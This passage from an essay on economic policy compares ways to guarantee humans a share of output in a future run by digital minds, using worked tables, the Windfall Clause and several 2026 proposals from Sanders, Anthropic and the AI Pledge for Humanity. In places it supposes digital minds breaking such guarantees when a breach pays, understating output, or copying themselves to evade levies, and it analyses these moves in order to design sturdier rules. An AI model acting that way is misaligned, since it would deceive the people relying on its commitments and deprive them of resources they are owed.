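| Fixed quantity | Impossible | 12,500 (all output) | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Fixed fraction | 0.63 | 1.25 | 125 | 12,500 | 125 million |
| Larger of the two | Impossible | 12,500 (all output) | 12,500 | 12,500 | 125 million |
| Sum of the two | Impossible | Impossible | 12,625 | 25,000 | 125 million |
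| Capped fraction | 0.63 | 1.25 | 125 | 12,500 | 1 million |
| Stepped rule | 3,125 | 6,250 | 18,625 | 31,000 | 125 million |

In the two smallest economies, the fixed quantity is either impossible to provide or leaves digital minds with nothing, and the fixed fraction leaves humans destitute. The larger-of rule and the sum solve the problem of growth but not the problem of low output. Only the stepped rule leaves something for both sides in every column, by giving humans less than Q when output is low. With enough steps, it could follow almost any path between a fixed quantity and a fixed fraction, including the fourth-root curve from Hong's theory. But each step adds a rate and a threshold for the parties to argue about.

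Combining the guarantees can also combine their weaknesses. Under the larger-of rule, digital minds always owe the larger payment, so the rule is as tempting to break as the more expensive guarantee would be on its own. In the earlier example, where the cost of a breach rises with the square root of output, digital minds would gain from breaking the rule while the economy is less than 100 times its present size, and again once it is more than a million times its present size. Capping the payment at a million dollars per person a year would remove the later danger. The total payment would stop rising at 8 quadrillion dollars a year, when a breach would cost almost 9 quadrillion, and the cost of a breach would keep rising.

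Digital minds might also break only part of a combined guarantee. This is a practical advantage of the sum, since different laws can protect its two parts. Suppose humans get Q from land they own outright and fR from a yearly levy. If digital minds abolish the levy, humans still have the land.

### When there is too little for everyone

Humans cannot receive 100 trillion dollars a year from an economy that produces 50 trillion. Even if they took everything, each would get only 6,250 dollars, and digital minds would have no electricity to run on. If those minds did most of the work, output would then collapse. The larger-of rule therefore has a serious flaw as insurance, because humans need the floor most when digital minds are least able to fund it.

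This may matter little at the start, because humans already receive nearly all the world's output and digital minds that don't exist yet have nothing to lose. The hard case is an economy that grows, fills with digital minds and then shrinks.

One repair is to limit the floor to a percentage of output, such as half. Humans would then receive

the larger of fR and F, where F is the smaller of Q and R/2.

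This rule gives each person 3,125 dollars at half of today's output, 6,250 at today's level, and the full 12,500 once output has doubled. In the worst case, digital minds would keep 25 trillion dollars, enough to buy a year's electricity for about 1.4 trillion of them at 18 dollars each. If there were 10 trillion digital minds, most would have to stop running. The limit also gives them a reason to understate output, as a fixed fraction does.

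The formula includes no reason for setting the limit at half. One argument for giving humans priority is that it may be possible to save a digital mind and restart it when conditions improve, whereas a human who runs out of food dies. This argument is good in a short slump but much weaker in a permanent decline, because the stored minds might never run again.

Humans could also prepare for a collapse by saving. Under the sum, they could live on Q and save fR, which at the crossover size would be enough each year to cover another year's floor. But they would need to save things that stay useful in a collapse, such as food stores or power stations that humans can run themselves, because shares in the digital minds' companies would lose value just when humans needed to sell them.

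### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a stepped rule for AI companies. Each company would promise to donate part of any profit so large that it could only come from an economically transformative breakthrough in AI, and would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning that much. The percentage it owed would rise with its profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

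The proposed rates are 0% on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. The table shows the total owed at the top of each bracket.

| Profit as a share of world output | Owed, as a share of world output | Owed, as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 100% | 47% | 47% |

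O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when world output is 268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first 268 billion. On the next 2.412 trillion it owes 1%, or 24.12 billion, and on the remaining 2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or 464 billion. The total is 488.12 billion dollars, a little under a tenth of its profit.

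The company always keeps at least half of each additional dollar, so it still has a reason to earn more. By making small payments in the 1% bracket, it would show that it meant to honour the promise and test the system before the large sums came due. Because the thresholds move with world output, inflation and ordinary growth don't push a company into a higher bracket.

This also means that the percentage does not rise just because the world gets richer. If the company's profit and world output both grow a thousandfold, it owes the same percentage as before. The percentage rises when one company earns a larger share of world output. Ten companies that each earn 1% of world output would together owe 0.09% of it, while a single company earning 10% would owe 20 times as much.

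That would be a serious gap in a guarantee funded by digital minds. A thousand owners who each earned 0.1% of world output would together earn all of it and owe nothing, and a mind that can copy itself could easily become a thousand owners. To reserve resources for humans, the brackets would have to apply to the combined income of all digital minds, or at least treat a mind and its copies as one owner.

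Signing early is cheap because the payment is unlikely to fall due. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion a year from 2060 onward. They put the expected cost at $649 million, using a discount rate of about 10%, though a rate of exactly 10% gives roughly $1 billion. The $649 million is only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor, Gilead Sciences, gave in cash in 2015.

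The low expected cost also matters legally, because American company directors must act in the company's interest and courts judge their decisions by what was reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the whole company at 100 million dollars earlier that year, and he eventually made more than 5.3 billion dollars from the options.

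But a company can make this promise at little cost and later find it expensive to keep. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use loopholes or accounting tricks, and they admit that careful drafting cannot stop a company from deliberately ignoring its commitment. A company earning a tenth of world output might also have more resources than the governments trying to enforce that commitment.

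"The Windfall Clause" accepts that taxation might be better overall. But supporters of the clause need to persuade only individual companies, not a political majority, and the money can cross borders. The paper also aims to keep signatories competitive with companies that don't sign. Digital minds who support a human reserve face the same danger of falling behind those who don't.

The clause contains no floor. If no company makes a windfall profit, nobody receives anything, and even after a windfall, distributors choose where the money goes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, has been designing a fund called the Windfall Trust that could add a floor. Everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. The trust would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and aim eventually to provide an income floor for everyone.

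### Proposals from 2026

Several recent proposals use similar rules to divide the gains from AI among humans. They show how people write such rules, but not how digital minds would treat those rules.

Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill on 18 June 2026 that would make large AI companies hand over half their stock to a federal fund. The bill had no number when it was published (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The one-time tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund.

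Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would receive a fraction of AI stock in a one-off grant. It would have to distribute 5% of its value a year, which Sanders expects to give every American more than $1,000 (Quartz, 2026). At the expected size of $7 trillion given in his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The payment has no floor, so if AI stocks lost 80% of their value, it would fall to about $200. If the shares earned only 5% a year, paying all of it out would keep the fund from growing, and it would shrink relative to a growing economy.

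The bill does address two ways companies could avoid the stock transfer. Quartz notes that companies reaching the revenue threshold later would also have to transfer stock, and that large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. Each company would therefore transfer stock once, but transfers would continue as new companies reached the threshold.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has met Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund built from AI companies' stock, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. Such a fund would also be a one-off grant. Its value to the public would depend on the percentage of stock transferred, the payout rule and whether newer companies had to join.

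In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would hold a stepped fraction of its shares. Anthropic calls this "a structure that increases the stake as the company grows". The fund starts with 5%, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The plan was at first subject to stockholder approval. After the company sold shares to the public at $83 each, UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which retells a TechCrunch report, said that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. The next step comes at about $124.50 a share.

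When the later steps happen depends on what "every 50%" means. If each step is a rise of half the original price, the fund could own 41% of the company once the shares reached ten times that price. If each step is a 50% rise from the previous threshold, it could own 15% at the same price. On the first reading, the fund's share under the formula would pass 100% at 25 times the original price, so the formula would need a ceiling. In October, Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that the company had not yet explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether there would be a ceiling.

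None of these increases is automatic. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and its board decides whether to add shares. The Crown had similar discretion under the Robinson Treaties and left the annuity unchanged for almost 150 years. No particular person has a right to the money either. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* quotes the company as saying it "might explore" large donations to non-profits or direct payments to specific populations.

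The AI Pledge for Humanity comes closest to combining a floor with a fraction. It calls for a "permanent, unconditional income floor" and a dividend that "grows with productivity", but doesn't specify an amount or a percentage. It has more than 1,000 signers and does not legally bind anyone who hasn't signed it. The Basic Income Earth Network's *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity* (2026) presents it as a challenge to AI leaders who say a basic income will be necessary.

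Some signers of Santens's *The AI Pledge for Humanity* (2026) also commit a share of their own income, ranging from 0.25% to 90% on the founding list, to basic-income charities, pilots and similar projects. These contributions are fractions, while the goal is a floor, and nothing ensures that they add up to it. If everyone on Earth gave 1% of their income, the total would pay each person about 125 dollars a year, so a floor of 12,500 dollars would need far larger contributions or a much larger economy.
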